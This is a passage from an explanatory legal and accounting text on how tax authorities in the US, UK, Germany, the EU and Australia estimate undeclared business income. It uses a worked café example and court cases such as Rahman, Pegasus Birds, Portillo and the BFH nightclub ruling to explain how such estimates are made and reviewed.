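The government must establish the opening net worth with reasonable certainty. It need not prove the exact figure, but it can't assume that the defendant had nothing. In *Merritt v. United States*, an appeals court later read *Holland* to mean that prosecutors have no case until they meet this requirement.

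The government must also follow up relevant explanations from the taxpayer that are consistent with innocence. If it doesn't, the trial judge may treat them as true and decide the evidence is too weak to go to the jury. This duty has limits. The government never investigated some distant incidents that the Hollands had relied on, but the Court thought these were too remote to matter.

Finally, the government needs evidence that the new wealth came from currently taxable income. A likely source is enough, and the Hollands' hotel was an obvious one. Its business had apparently grown, yet they reported about a quarter of the profit that the previous management had declared for a comparable period. The U.S. Supreme Court later held in *United States v. Massei* (1958) that prosecutors need not prove a likely source if their evidence rules out every possible nontaxable source.

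### How much less a civil assessment requires

The Hollands faced criminal punishment, so the government also had to prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt. It had to show that they had evaded the tax wilfully, which an understatement alone could not prove. The judge had to explain to the jury the method's assumptions and the inferences it allowed for and against the accused. These three rules do not apply when the IRS only wants to collect the tax.

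The IRS's instructions for civil examiners include the requirements about opening net worth, leads and a likely source, but in a less demanding form. An indirect method need not be exact, as long as it is reasonable in the circumstances. The examiner need only indicate a possible source of the extra income, for instance by showing that the café could have served more customers than the declared sales imply. He should still discuss the discrepancy with the owner, consider any credible explanation she gives, and check it with other people where appropriate. But if she paid for something in cash, she must show that the cash came from an untaxed source.

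Criminal investigators also have to leave out amounts that a civil examiner could include. The IRS does not let them add everyday cash spending, such as groceries, to a bank-deposits calculation unless they can document it. Without receipts or other proof of the café owner's $12,000, they would put her income at $108,000. They must also not count honest bookkeeping errors against the suspect, and should generally allow doubtful business expenses. The IRS might therefore use a smaller figure for undeclared income when prosecuting someone than when taxing her.

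Civil examiners can't make up her living costs, however. If she disputes the result, the IRS does not let them close the case using the rough budget they drew from national statistics as a first check. In court, section 7491(b) of the Internal Revenue Code puts the burden of proof on the IRS for any individual's income that it reconstructed solely from statistics about unrelated taxpayers.

If the café owner tells a civil examiner about the $40,000 in her safe, she will need evidence, such as old bank withdrawals or a relative who had seen the cash. If she had said at the first interview that she kept no cash at home, her claim would probably fail. In a prosecution, she could give the investigators the relative's name, and if they never contacted the relative, the judge could treat her account of the money as true.

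## Estimating income from quantities, margins and comparable businesses

A café owner may be able to hide holidays she pays for in cash from the tax office, but she has to buy coffee, milk and bread to run her café. An examiner who finds out how much she bought can estimate her sales. He can also count the meals served, watch the till for a week, or look at what similar cafés earn.

The American café declared sales of $300,000, while its bank deposits suggested $350,000. Suppose $140,000 of its $230,000 in costs went on food and drink, and the rest on rent, wages and other bills.

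### Markup on goods bought

A markup is what a business adds to the cost of its goods, as a percentage of that cost. If the café sells its food and drink at a markup of 150 per cent, then:

sales = cost of goods sold × (1 + markup) = $140,000 × 2.5 = $350,000

The markup is easy to confuse with the gross margin, which is the same profit as a share of the selling price. A sandwich that costs $4 and sells for $10 has a markup of 150 per cent and a gross margin of 60 per cent. An examiner who mistook the 60 per cent for a markup would estimate the café's sales at only $224,000.

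The formula requires the cost of the goods the café used during the year, which may differ from the cost of what it bought. Haufe's *Wie der Wareneinsatz ermittelt wird*, a German publisher's guide to stock accounting, gives the example of a trader who starts the year with stock worth €120,000, buys another €240,000 and has €105,000 left at the end, so he has used €255,000. The café's case is simpler because it holds little stock, and about the same amount each December.

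The examiner also has to weight each markup by how much the café spends on those goods. Suppose it spends $125,000 on food, sold at a markup of 120 per cent, and $15,000 on drinks, sold at a markup of 400 per cent. Its sales are then $275,000 plus $75,000, or $350,000 again. If the examiner applied the simple average of the two markups, 260 per cent, to the full $140,000, he would estimate sales of $504,000.

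The markup should preferably come from the business's own prices and invoices. In an example from Tax Adviser, a British officer checks a tobacconist's purchase invoices for a representative period and finds that the tobacconist should be making 15 per cent on his goods. The officer can then apply that rate to the past four years without checking every return.

Sometimes the examiner can take the markup from the books and apply it to purchases that the books leave out. *Unmittelbarkeit der Beweisaufnahme; Ablauf einer Zeugenvernehmung* (2026), a decision of Germany's Federal Fiscal Court (Bundesfinanzhof, BFH), concerns a restaurant whose wholesaler had two customer accounts with deliveries to the restaurant's address. The second account was in the name of a man nobody could identify, at an address that did not exist, and none of its purchases appeared in the restaurant's books. The tax office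 applied the restaurant's recorded markup to these purchases and added €91,400 to its sales for 2013 and €127,700 for 2014.

A lower court upheld the bills. The BFH sent the case back because that court had relied on a salesman's earlier statement to investigators without putting it to him when he testified. The BFH did not criticise the use of the markup. If the restaurant had also failed to record some sales of goods whose purchase it had recorded, the recorded markup would have been too low, so any error of that kind favoured the owner.

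The EU Court of Justice had already allowed a similar inference in 2016, in *Marinova* (C-576/15). Suppliers had invoiced a Bulgarian shopkeeper for goods that were neither in her stock nor in her accounts. The Court held that EU VAT law did not prevent the tax authority from presuming that she had sold the goods, or from working out the taxable amount from the facts it had, as long as the national rules went no further than necessary to collect the right tax and prevent evasion. The authority has to presume the price as well as the sale, because a supplier's invoice doesn't show whether the goods were resold or for how much.

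The IRS lets civil examiners use the markup method. Until there are court precedents, however, it wants criminal investigators to use a percentage markup only on a limited basis, and never just to corroborate another method.

### Units times price

If the examiner knows how many meals the café sold and at what price, he doesn't need a markup. Selling 28,000 meals at an average of $12.50 brings in $350,000. The price is usually on the menu, but he may have to infer the number of meals from something the café uses once per sale, such as a takeaway box.

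An examiner can also estimate sales from a recipe. An Austrian case in Findok, the finance ministry's database of tax decisions, concerned a business with no electronic till data and no delivery notes. The owner, with his son interpreting, told the examiner that a batch of dough made with 20 kilograms of flour yielded 180 to 200 flatbreads. At that rate, a tonne of flour would make 9,000 to 10,000. The higher figure is 11 per cent above the lower, before any adjustment for burnt bread or discounts.

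The BFH's *Urteil vom 18. Juni 2025, X R 19/21* (2025) concerned a Hamburg nightclub whose owner had taken cash in up to five open drawers and written the day's total on slips of paper, without recording individual sales. The examiner took the drinks delivered between January and May 2013 and priced them using the club's 2015 menu. On his figures, the club had declared only 42.61 per cent of what it could have earned. The owner attributed the gap to spillage, staff drinks and free drinks, but had no supporting documents. The examiner allowed 10 per cent for all three and arrived at a markup of 554.80 per cent.

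The owner later argued that an allowance of 33 or even 50 per cent would have been more realistic. Either would have cut the estimate sharply, but on the examiner's figures even 50 per cent would not have explained the whole discrepancy, because half of the possible sales is still more than 42.61 per cent.

The owner had a better objection about the cocktails, because the examiner had assumed how much spirit went into each one. Hamburg's tax court found that the recipes changed with fashion and that the club also sold "jumbo" cocktails at reduced prices, so it rejected the calculation. The BFH thought the rejection went too far, because the lower court could have asked the owner for his recipes or made a deduction for the jumbo cocktails. If he could no longer produce the recipes, he would have to accept the uncertainty.

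As with deposits and net worth, the agreement between the café's two estimates means little if the examiner worked out the number of meals from the same invoices he used for the cost of goods. The $140,000 of food and drink made 28,000 meals at a cost of $5 each, and the $12.50 price is a 150 per cent markup on that $5, so both methods must give the same total.

### A test period projected over the year

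The examiner can make a more independent check by observing the café's takings. If he records $7,000 in one week, and the café opens for 50 weeks a year, he again estimates $350,000. This estimate depends on the week being typical rather than on the invoices.

British officers call this kind of observation invigilation. In *Neoterick UK* (2022), a case summarised by Tax Adviser, officers spent twelve hours over two trading days at a Subway franchise. They also bought two toasted sandwiches, which carry VAT, and found that the staff had recorded them as zero-rated. The company failed to explain the discrepancies and lost its appeal. Twelve hours is a short sample, but the officers were measuring the share of sales that carried VAT, which probably varies less from month to month than the number of customers.

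The examiner must also know how many times to count the test period. In a case before the BFH (2025), a trader insisted that her business had regularly produced on five days a week, not six. At the same daily output, assuming six days instead of five raises the estimate by 20 per cent.

Suppose the café is by the sea and the examiner came in July. Takings are $7,000 a week for the 20 weeks of the season and $5,500 a week for the other 30. The year's sales are then $140,000 plus $165,000, or $305,000. This removes almost all of the discrepancy with her return, even though the examiner counted the July takings correctly.

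### Which assumption carries the result

The purchases and the observed takings may be accurate to the dollar, but each estimate also relies on a disputed assumption to convert them into a year's sales. The table shows the result of changing one assumption at a time, compared with the $300,000 the owner declared.

| Assumption changed | Estimated sales | Above declared sales |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | $350,000 | $50,000 |
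| Average price of $11.50 a meal, not $12.50 | $322,000 | $22,000 |
| 10% of the food and drink wasted | $315,000 | $15,000 |
| Test week fell in high season | $305,000 | $5,000 |

If the café throws away a tenth of what it buys, it sells goods that cost $126,000, and at the same markup they bring in $315,000. Allowing for this waste lowers the estimate of total sales by 10 per cent but lowers the estimate of undeclared sales by 70 per cent, because undeclared sales are the difference between estimated and declared sales, which is small compared with either. If the café wastes 14.3 per cent, the estimate equals the declared sales and the examiner has no undeclared sales to tax.

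Small allowances also add up. With 10 per cent wastage and an average price of $11.50, the markup and unit methods both give $289,800, which is less than the owner declared. An examiner who wants to rely on the $350,000 should therefore spend more time on wastage and discounts than on rechecking the invoices. Tax Adviser suggests advisers ask whether an officer has allowed for the beer a pub loses in weekly pipe cleaning, or for a restaurant's Monday two-for-one deals.

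Agreement between the methods can help narrow these assumptions. If the test week was typical and the till showed $6,300, the year's sales would be $315,000, which fits the markup estimate with 10 per cent wastage. But choosing the wastage rate to make the two figures match would be a mistake, because they would then no longer be separate evidence.

### Comparing margins week by week

The German time-series comparison (*Zeitreihenvergleich*) combines a markup with a test period. Mandat im Blickpunkt's *Darf der Betriebsprüfer auf Grundlage eines Zeitreihenvergleichs schätzen?* (2016), an article in a German professional journal, explains the standard version. The examiner works out the goods used and the takings for every week of the year to get each week's markup. A restaurant that takes €6,000 in a week on goods costing €2,400 has a markup of 150 per cent. The examiner then averages the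 markup over each run of ten consecutive weeks, finds the highest average, and applies it to the goods for the whole year.

The reasoning is that a trader who hides sales may be less careful, or more honest, in some weeks than in others, so her highest ten-week markup might show what she really earns on her goods. But G wie Gastro, a German restaurant-trade publication, points out that even an honest trader's highest ten-week markup must exceed her average for the year.

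Stock bought earlier can have the same effect. Suppose that, over ten weeks, the café takes $70,000 on food and drink costing $28,000, a markup of 150 per cent. It bought $3,000 of the coffee and tins before the ten weeks began, so its invoices for the period come to $25,000. Using those invoices, the examiner calculates a markup of 180 per cent and estimates the year's sales at $392,000, which is $42,000 too high because he missed the earlier purchases.

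The BFH limited the method in a judgment of 25 March 2015 (X R 20/13). According to Mandat im Blickpunkt, examiners may use it only if the ratio of sales to purchases stays largely constant throughout the year. The journal gives the hypothetical example of a small Munich pub that takes 20 per cent off food and drink during Bayern Munich's home matches, and 30 per cent off for three hours after a win. If a beer costs the pub €2 and normally sells for €5, the larger discount cuts the markup from 150 to 75 per cent. The ten weeks with the highest markup would probably fall in the summer break, when there are no matches, so the examiner would tax the pub as if it had never given a discount.

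How far an examiner can rely on the comparison also depends on what else is wrong with the books. If they comply with the formal rules, the comparison alone normally cannot prove them false. If they break the formal rules but nobody has shown that the figures are wrong, the examiner must first consider methods that take better account of the individual business. If none is available, he can use the comparison's result as a rough guide to how much to add, but cannot simply adopt it. He may use a technically correct comparison to set the amount only if other evidence has established that the books are wrong in substance and no more accurate method is apparent.

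### The German table of sector ratios

If a business's own figures are too poor for any of these methods, the examiner can use figures from other businesses. Germany's finance ministry publishes a table, the *Richtsatzsammlung*, that gives low, middle and high markups for about 75 classes of business. It adds results from about 5,000 audited businesses a year. According to Haufe, when a trader's markup is low for her sector, the tax office presumes that she has left out sales.

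The nightclub case eventually turned on this table. Having rejected the examiner's calculation, the Hamburg court chose a markup of 300 per cent from the range for restaurants and pubs. The competing figures for 2013 show how much depended on the choice:

| Basis | Markup | Sales per €100 of drinks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Owner's return | 148.5% | €248.50 |
| Table, low | 186% | €286.00 |
| Table, middle | 257% | €357.00 |
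| Hamburg court | 300% | €400.00 |
| Table, high | 400% | €500.00 |
| Examiner | 554.8% | €654.80 |

The BFH set the judgment aside on 18 June 2025. It confirmed that the club's cash records were so poor that the tax office could estimate its sales. Tax offices and courts are in principle free to choose between equally suitable methods, but they must prefer a more accurate method to a less accurate one. A calculation from the business's own data is normally more reliable than a comparison with other businesses, and the Hamburg court had not adequately explained why it abandoned a calculation based on the club's own purchases.

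It also had not explained why a nightclub should have the same markup as a restaurant. The table listed beer halls and wine bars separately but did not include nightclubs. Nightclub guests pay to get in and need not drink anything, whereas a restaurant earns its money from what its guests consume. The owner had also said that many of his customers were schoolchildren with little money, and the tax office had not denied it. An internal tax-office report on nightclubs, which the Hamburg court had used in an earlier round of the case, warned that restaurant ratios were "not transferable" to them.

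The BFH sent the case back and suggested recalculating from the purchases. The tax office had already lowered its bills to match the 300 per cent markup, so the new estimate could not exceed that amount. The owner had proposed adding 5 per cent to his declared figures, but the BFH warned that he might have to accept a very rough result because his cash records were so bad.

### Doubts about the table itself

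The BFH also expressed "considerable doubts" about the table, in a long passage that does not bind other courts because it was not needed to decide the case. It objected mainly to how businesses are selected for the table. The ministry's own 1985 statistical report assumed a random sample. In practice, local tax offices supply results from businesses they were auditing anyway. A computer picks some of these businesses at random, and officials then drop any they don't consider worth auditing. This makes sense for catching tax evaders, but the remaining businesses are not a representative sample of their trade.

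Other choices probably push the ratios up. The ministry leaves out businesses that made a loss because it considers them abnormal. The BFH replied that even a normal restaurant can lose money, usually because of rent and wages, not because it sells food for less than the ingredients cost. The ministry then discards the highest and lowest 10 per cent of the remaining markups, so it trims the bottom of the range twice. It also doesn't correct the table when a business wins an appeal against its audit. The BFH accepted that waiting for appeals would take too long, but thought a general deduction might be needed to compensate for the uncorrected figures.

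The ministry argued that the wide ranges allowed for local differences. It said that businesses with higher rents charge higher prices, so their markups hardly change. The BFH found this illogical. If a café in Munich and one in a poor rural district pay about the same for coffee, and the Munich café charges more to cover its rent, its markup must be higher. Some ranges are also so wide that they exclude very little. In the table for 2014, markups ran from 257 to 1,329 per cent for hotels and guesthouses, and from 43 to 1,900 per cent for mobile phones and other telecoms equipment.

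The ministry claimed about 97 per cent confidence that at least 70 per cent of businesses fall within the published range. Even with a perfect sample, up to 30 per cent could fall outside it without having hidden anything. The BFH insisted that the examiner justify the middle figure for the particular business, even though it may be the best guess when nothing else is known. He should first narrow the range using facts such as the business's location and customers, and then give reasons for a figure within the narrower range.

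The BFH did not want to abolish such tables, which it considers necessary when a business's own records are useless. It also allows tax authorities to use databases that the public can't see. But a court may ask how the authority compiled the figures, and if the authority refuses to answer, even for reasons of tax secrecy, the figures lose weight as evidence. *BFH-Entscheidung zur Schätzung nach der amtlichen Richtsatzsammlung*, a set of slides published by Berliner Steuergespräche, suggests that the ministry could make the sample random with little effort because it already has the necessary organisation. It proposes that examiners with no better method keep using the table in the meantime, with deductions where appropriate.

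### What a comparable can and cannot show

The EU Court of Justice considered a related Italian method in *Fontana* (C-648/16, 2018). Italy's tax authority used "sector studies", statistical models of what a given type of business should earn, and assessed a professional whose declared turnover was well below the model's figure. She argued that the authority had used the study for the wrong profession. The Court accepted that a serious discrepancy could justify an assessment based on a sector study. However, the taxpayer must be able to challenge the result with evidence, including evidence that the study is inaccurate or doesn't fit her business, and to deduct the VAT she has paid on her purchases.

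The Australian Taxation Office compares businesses mainly to decide which ones to look at more closely. It publishes benchmarks for small businesses in many industries, usually as a range for the cost of sales or total expenses as a share of turnover, and the ranges vary with the size of the business. A result outside the range may lead the office to ask for an explanation, but doesn't prove that the return is wrong. If the owner's records can't support her return, the office may use the benchmark to estimate her income.

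Suppose the café were in Australia, with the same figures in Australian dollars, and that the benchmark for cafés of its size put the cost of goods at 33 to 40 per cent of turnover (an invented range). The café's cost of goods was 46.7 per cent of its declared sales of $300,000. That is unusually high and gives the office a good reason to ask about it, but an honest café could also have such a ratio if it had low prices, large portions or a cook who wastes food.

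The benchmark alone cannot show what this café earned. Goods costing $140,000 imply sales of $350,000 at the top of the benchmark range and about $424,000 at the bottom, but actual sales could still be the $300,000 reported on the return. The American rule on statistics about unrelated taxpayers reflects a similar caution.

The Australian and German figures can also err in opposite directions. The Australian office calculates its benchmarks from the returns that businesses file. If many cafés hide part of their cash sales, the cost of goods will look high across the industry, and a café that hides the same share will appear normal. The German table avoids some of this by using audited results, but officials picked the businesses in that sample for other reasons. Sorting businesses by size is also circular, because an owner who hides enough sales may end up in a lower turnover band with a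 different range. An examiner can correct for that only if he knows something about the café itself, such as its menu prices or how much food it throws away.

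## Testing whether the estimate is a judgment or a guess

All these methods depend on some assumption that the officer can't fully check, such as how much food a café throws away, so a reviewer can't reject an estimate just because it contains guesswork. Before considering the amount, the reviewer asks whether the officer reasoned from evidence to a figure or simply picked one. A British tribunal may cancel the whole bill if the officer simply picked a figure, but will usually just reduce it if he reasoned badly.

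### What "best of their judgment" requires

The British test comes from *Van Boeckel*, the pub case Mr Justice Woolf decided in December 1980. Officers of Customs and Excise, which collected VAT before HMRC, had estimated the tax for the whole period from five weeks of the pub's takings, without visiting the pub or interviewing its manager. Lord Justice Chadwick quoted Woolf's reasoning at length in the Court of Appeal case *Rahman v Commissioners of Customs and Excise* (2002).

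Woolf required officers to have some material, consider it honestly and fairly, and reach a reasonable decision. They may not choose a figure they believe is higher than the tax that could be due and leave the trader to get it reduced on appeal.

Officers don't have to look for more material, because the trader has the main duty to work out his own tax. Woolf thought it good practice for them to make all reasonable enquiries, since this would prevent many appeals. But he doubted that a trader could often win an appeal by naming an enquiry they had failed to make. If officers investigate, they must take account of what they find.

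The tribunal in *Van Boeckel* had lowered the bill to allow for pilferage. The taxpayer argued that if the officers had missed this, they could not have used their best judgment. Woolf disagreed, because the tribunal could prefer a different allowance without finding the officers' view unreasonable.

In a later case, *McCourtie*, a tribunal added that officers should gather facts objectively and interpret them intelligently, do their sums correctly, and use representative samples. HMRC's guidance repeats these points for VAT and, in *EAIG13200*, for excise duties. They make more sense as advice to officers than as conditions for a valid assessment, because the courts have upheld assessments with serious arithmetic errors. In 2026, the First-tier Tribunal still started from Woolf's principles in *Complete Electrical Services (NW) Limited v The Commissioners for HMRC*.

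### The double-counted beer

Mohamed Rahman owned the Khayam Restaurant in Evesham. Two officers visited in November 1994 and learned that he was about to sell it, so they had only a few hours to devise a check on his returns. They applied markups to his drinks purchases to estimate drinks sales. Six weeks of meal bills suggested that drinks made up 14 per cent of all sales, so they divided the drinks estimate by 0.14 to estimate total sales. They sent the calculation to his accountants for comment, received no reply, and issued the tax bill about eight weeks later.

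They had counted some beer twice, once from the invoices and again from the delivery notes. They had also recorded £804 of spirits instead of £314. The Court of Appeal set out the effect of correcting these mistakes, along with a small agreed change to the wine:

| | Officers' figure | Corrected figure |
|---|---:|---:|
| Drinks sales in the year | £23,410 | £18,855 |
| Total sales in the year | £167,214 | £134,678 |
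| VAT due for the year | £29,428 | £23,734 |
| VAT declared | £19,531 | £19,531 |
| Shortfall for the year | £9,897 | £4,203 |
| Bill for all seven quarters | £17,249 | £7,316 |

Every extra £1 of drinks added about £7 to total sales, so a fairly small error in the purchases figure more than doubled the bill. Rahman argued that officers using their best judgment could not have been so far wrong given the material they had.

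Chadwick replied that this didn't follow. When a tribunal reaches a very different figure from the officers', it should ask why. It may have made different assumptions, for example about wastage. The officers may have made a mistake, in which case the tribunal should ask whether people making "an honest and genuine attempt" to work out the tax could have made it. If nobody can explain the difference, the tribunal may infer that the officers' figure was arbitrary. Here, haste and double counting explained the difference, so the reduced bill stood.

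### Why the tribunal should usually start with the amount

Tribunals had come to hear these appeals in two stages. They first decided whether the officers had used their best judgment, looking only at what the officers had at the time. If so, they then decided the right amount of tax, using any evidence that had emerged since.

Rahman's first hearing, in 1997, shows how the two-stage approach could go wrong. One of the two tribunal members thought the assessment was arbitrary, partly because the officers had ignored changes in stock. The chairman disagreed and used his casting vote. The dissenting member then took no part in deciding the amount, and the chairman seems to have thought that his answer to the first question also settled the amount, so nobody properly considered how much Rahman owed. Mr Justice Carnwath sent the case back in 1998, warning against "over-rigid adherence to the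 two-stage approach". Rahman's final appeal failed in December 2002, almost eight years after the officers had issued the bill.

Chadwick advised tribunals to concentrate on how much tax the trader owes. If the answer is close to the assessment, there is little point in asking how well the officers reasoned. If it is very different, the tribunal can look for an explanation. He expected few cases in which officers had ignored information from the trader or could offer no basis for their figure. Even in those cases, he thought a tribunal could set the correct amount instead of cancelling the assessment.

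### An estimate built on one vanload of birds

*Pegasus Birds* tested this approach on a much larger disagreement. The company ran a pet shop, and in 1996 its director, Brett Hammond, pleaded guilty to VAT offences. He and another dealer, Eric Foster, had bought live birds in Belgium and the Netherlands and sold them in England for cash. Customs then billed the company £658,388, assuming it had left about 82 per cent of its sales out of its books. Mr Justice Patten described the four assumptions behind the figure in the High Court's judgment, *Customs and Excise v Pegasus Birds Ltd* (2003).

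| Assumption | Evidence for it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pegasus took part in 166 trips | Officers followed Foster's vans six times, and each time the vans unloaded at Pegasus | On four of those occasions the officers already knew that Pegasus was involved |
| Each trip brought back £18,508 of goods | Invoices for a single trip in May 1995 | One trip may not be typical, and one of its suppliers took a cheque, so that purchase was not off the books |
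| 57% of the goods went to Pegasus | A Dutch dealer had marked some invoices "O" for Pegasus and "X" for Foster | He had marked only three pairs |
| Pegasus sold them at a markup of 150% | An agreed figure | The company's own accountant accepted it |

Together, these figures imply that Pegasus made about £26,400 of secret sales from each trip. The case for 166 trips looks especially weak. If Pegasus had taken part in only half of them, there would be about a 1 in 64 chance of finding it in all six of six random checks, so that result would be strong evidence. But if only two of the checks were random, the chance of finding it in both would be 1 in 4.

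The tribunal also checked the estimate against evidence about the business. To reach the estimated sales, Pegasus would have had to sell its entire stock every 11 or 12 days. Two customs officers had inspected the business in January 1994 and found no apparent reason to doubt its records. The 40 boxes of papers that investigators later seized contained no sign of hidden assets. After 42 days of hearings, the tribunal concluded that the assessment was wholly unreasonable and cancelled it. It indicated that it would have put the tax at no more than £27,000, about 4% of the bill.

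Patten reversed that decision. He held that the tribunal could disagree with every assumption the officer had made, but that it had inferred from the size of the disagreement that the officer had closed his mind to the evidence, without considering whether he might have made an honest mistake. Even negligence would not make the assessment invalid. The tribunal would have to find "a conscious or irrational failure to place a reasonable interpretation on the evidence". The company's accountant had at one stage alleged bad faith, but the company dropped those allegations.

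The company's barrister, Eleanor Sharpston, objected that this test placed an almost impossible burden on the trader, because a reviewer could set an assessment aside only for a lack of good faith, not for an absurd result alone. Patten answered that the trader can also appeal the amount. The tribunal can then look at all the evidence afresh and reduce an excessive bill, even if the officer calculated it honestly.

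An error usually lowers the bill instead of voiding the assessment. By the time a case reaches a tribunal, the time limit for a new assessment may have passed. If one bad assumption cancelled the old one, a trader who had hidden £100,000 of sales could pay nothing because the officer had estimated £150,000. Patten thought traders often attacked the officer's judgment for this tactical reason.

His answer to Sharpston is persuasive only if the trader can afford to use the other remedy. The accountant's work for Pegasus cost an estimated £1 million, more than the tax in dispute. A trader must also normally pay the assessed tax before appealing, unless this would cause hardship. An honest but wildly excessive bill can therefore do the trader a lot of harm before a tribunal corrects it.

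In July 2004, the Court of Appeal upheld Patten's ruling on the assessment in *Pegasus Birds Ltd v Commissioners of HM Customs and Excise*. The judges explained that a wholly unreasonable figure is a sign that the officer may not have made an honest and genuine attempt, and that "wholly unreasonable" is not a separate test. The duty to consider the material fairly does not entitle a trader to cross-examine officers at length about whether they read every document.

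According to Taxation's *Tax Cases* (2004), the court also told tribunals to make traders set out any challenge to best judgment in full before the hearing. Traders who allege dishonesty must give details, and Customs must answer in writing, before anyone questions the officers about it. The tribunal should usually deal with the amount first and leave best judgment until the end. The case went back for a decision on the amount, which was still unsettled more than seven years after the assessment.

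### "Naked" assessments in the United States

American courts ask a similar question, but they use it to decide whether an IRS assessment is presumed correct. Normally it is, and it stands unless the taxpayer shows that it is wrong. In *United States v. Janis* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court recognised a narrow exception for a "naked" assessment, one "without any foundation whatsoever".

The painter Ramon Portillo won on this ground in the Fifth Circuit in *Portillo v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1991), a case the IRS now cites as a warning to its examiners. Portillo declared $10,800 for his work for a contractor named Navarro, who reported paying him $35,305. Portillo could not produce his ledger because someone had stolen it from his truck. Navarro could produce cheques for $13,925 and claimed to have paid the other $21,380 in cash, for which he had no records.

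The IRS had a chance to catch the problem itself. The agent had tried an indirect method, but an internal reviewer didn't think it supported the extra income and suggested checking Navarro's own tax return. The agent replied that Portillo had to prove he had not received the money, and the IRS sent the bill.

The court faulted the IRS for not investigating. It cited *Weimerskirch v. Commissioner*, a 1979 Ninth Circuit decision, among the cases that require some supporting evidence before the presumption applies to unreported income. Several of those cases involved illegal earnings, but the court saw no reason to treat a painter worse than a criminal. It is hard for a taxpayer to prove that he did not receive cash. The IRS could have supported its claim by examining Portillo's net worth, bank deposits or spending. Portillo had no bank account, but if he had received the $21,380, he must have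 spent it or kept it somewhere.

This requirement is easy to meet. Courts don't normally examine the evidence behind an IRS assessment, even if it includes hearsay that would be inadmissible at trial. They ask whether the assessment has a factual foundation, and usually consider the quality of that foundation only when the parties argue about the amount. Although the court was sympathetic to Portillo, it denied him $7,462 of deductions because he could not show that he had bought supplies in 18 weeks for which invoices were missing. He had relied on a paint shop to keep them.

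A reviewer can apply even this modest test only if he can see how the IRS reached its figure. Schoenfeld, in *A Critique of the Internal Revenue Service's Refusal to Disclose* (2000), complained that the agency often refused to reveal its calculations in civil fraud cases and that the Tax Court usually let it. He was a law professor who had represented a taxpayer in such a case, so he was not neutral, but his objection seems right. In the Khayam case, the officers' written schedule made it possible to find the double-counted beer. If they had disclosed only the total, Rahman could have said that it was too high but could not have said why.

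### The bookmaker who destroyed his betting sheets

An officer may have real evidence and still use it in a way that makes no sense for the business. In the United States Tax Court's *Rainwater v. Comm'r* (1954), H. T. Rainwater, an illegal bookmaker in Miami, recorded every bet on large sheets and destroyed them within a day or so, in case the police raided him. He kept only daily summaries of the money that came in and went out. The tax commissioner accepted the totals for bets but ignored the payouts. He assumed that Rainwater and his partners had kept 15 per cent of the bets, before expenses, because racetracks kept that share.

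A racetrack's income doesn't depend on which horse wins, because it takes its share of the bets and divides the rest among the winners. A bookmaker can lose heavily if many of his customers back the same winner. For one of Rainwater's partnerships, the commissioner's method produced an estimated profit of $14,350.64 in 1950. Rainwater had reported a loss of $429.88, and his partner had been so disappointed with the business that he went back to plastering.

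The government called an expert who had managed a syndicate of between 28 and 55 bookmakers in Miami Beach hotels. They had made about 11 per cent in summer and 17 per cent in winter. The 15 per cent falls within that range, but their results were a poor guide to Rainwater's profits. The syndicate supervised its bookmakers closely and taught them to "lay off" risky bets by placing some of the money with other bookmakers, which Rainwater rarely did.

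Judge Raum had better evidence in the summaries. The partners had used them every month to divide the profits and had no reason to accept figures that cheated them. Raum disapproved of destroying the betting sheets and accepted that it might justify a reasonable reconstruction. But he held that the court could not approve a tax bill "merely because records have been destroyed", and that Congress could pass a law if it wanted to punish people for destroying records. He rejected the bill, apart from a small correction for expenses that Rainwater had deducted twice.

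### May the officer choose the highest plausible figure?

Even a sound method often gives a range, and the officer has to choose a number within it. Patten discussed *Spillane* (1990), in which a man made and sold counterfeit music tapes, kept no records, and refused to tell officers whether he sold them wholesale or retail. The officer assumed a price of £2 a tape, the highest the evidence could justify. When more information emerged, Customs cut the bill by about £40,000.

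Mr Justice Simon Brown upheld the original assessment. He saw no reason to go below the top of the range when the trader's dishonesty had hidden the facts, and called choosing a lower figure "objectionably arbitrary". That goes too far as a point about accuracy, because if every price between £1 and £2 were equally likely, £1.50 would be a more accurate estimate than £2.

Charging the top of the range makes more sense as an incentive to disclose. Suppose the evidence shows only that a trader who won't produce his records owes between £10,000 and £50,000. If the officer always charges the midpoint of £30,000, a trader who owes £15,000 will produce his records, but one who owes £45,000 will withhold them and save £15,000. If the officer charges £50,000, both have a reason to disclose. The incentive doesn't work on a trader whose books burned in an accident, because he has no records to produce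 and would be charged the maximum anyway. *Spillane* involved a dishonest trader, and there is a good case for limiting it to people who are withholding evidence.

The top of the range also becomes less believable as the officer makes more assumptions. In a calculation like the one for Pegasus, the officer multiplies four numbers. If each is 25 per cent above the truth, the result is 144 per cent too high. Each number might be possible on its own, but all four are unlikely to be so far out in the same direction. A careful officer would calculate the whole range and check whether the highest total is realistic for a shop of that size.

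German tax offices sometimes add a safety surcharge (*Sicherheitszuschlag*), a lump sum or a percentage of declared sales, for income that a business with defective books has probably left out. The 5 per cent that the Hamburg nightclub owner offered to add to his own figures would have worked in much the same way. The method is convenient when nobody can calculate the missing sales, but a percentage surcharge can be larger for a business that hid less. Suppose two cafés each took €300,000, and one declared €290,000 and the other €150,000. A 10 per cent surcharge adds €29,000 for the first café, which left out €10,000, and €15,000 for the second, which left out €150,000.

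The officer therefore needs a reason for the percentage. A time-series comparison, used as a rough guide, at least connects the surcharge to the business. An officer who adds 10 per cent for untidy books and 20 per cent for very untidy ones is basing the surcharge on the quality of the bookkeeping rather than on sales.

### When caution becomes punishment

A cautious estimate may be higher than the tax the trader probably owes, but officers may not charge more than they believe he could owe. *Van Boeckel* and *Spillane* are consistent on this point. A deliberately impossible figure, meant to frighten someone into filing a return, would fail this test in Britain.

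Patten also quoted Lord Russell, who said in a 1937 appeal to the Privy Council from India that the officer must make what he honestly believes to be a "fair estimate" and must not act vindictively. Russell accepted that there would be guesswork, but said it must be "honest guess-work". This test is a little stricter than *Spillane*, since an officer can think a figure possible without thinking it fair. The two are easier to reconcile if the officer reduces a high figure when better evidence arrives, as Customs did for the tapes, because keeping it would no longer be cautious.

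Schoenfeld describes an American practice that seems to go further than a best-judgment estimate should. When several people have shared the proceeds of a crime, the IRS may take a "protective position" and attribute all or nearly all of the money to each of them. If five people took $1 million between them, it could claim that each had an income of $1 million. The five claims can't all be true, though any one of them might be. The IRS does this because it doesn't know how they divided the money and wants to avoid losing tax on part of it. But for a minor participant who received $20,000, the result looks very much like a punishment. American law already has a separate penalty for civil tax fraud, 75 per cent of the underpaid tax, and the IRS must prove the fraud before imposing that penalty.

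### Two assessments of the same café

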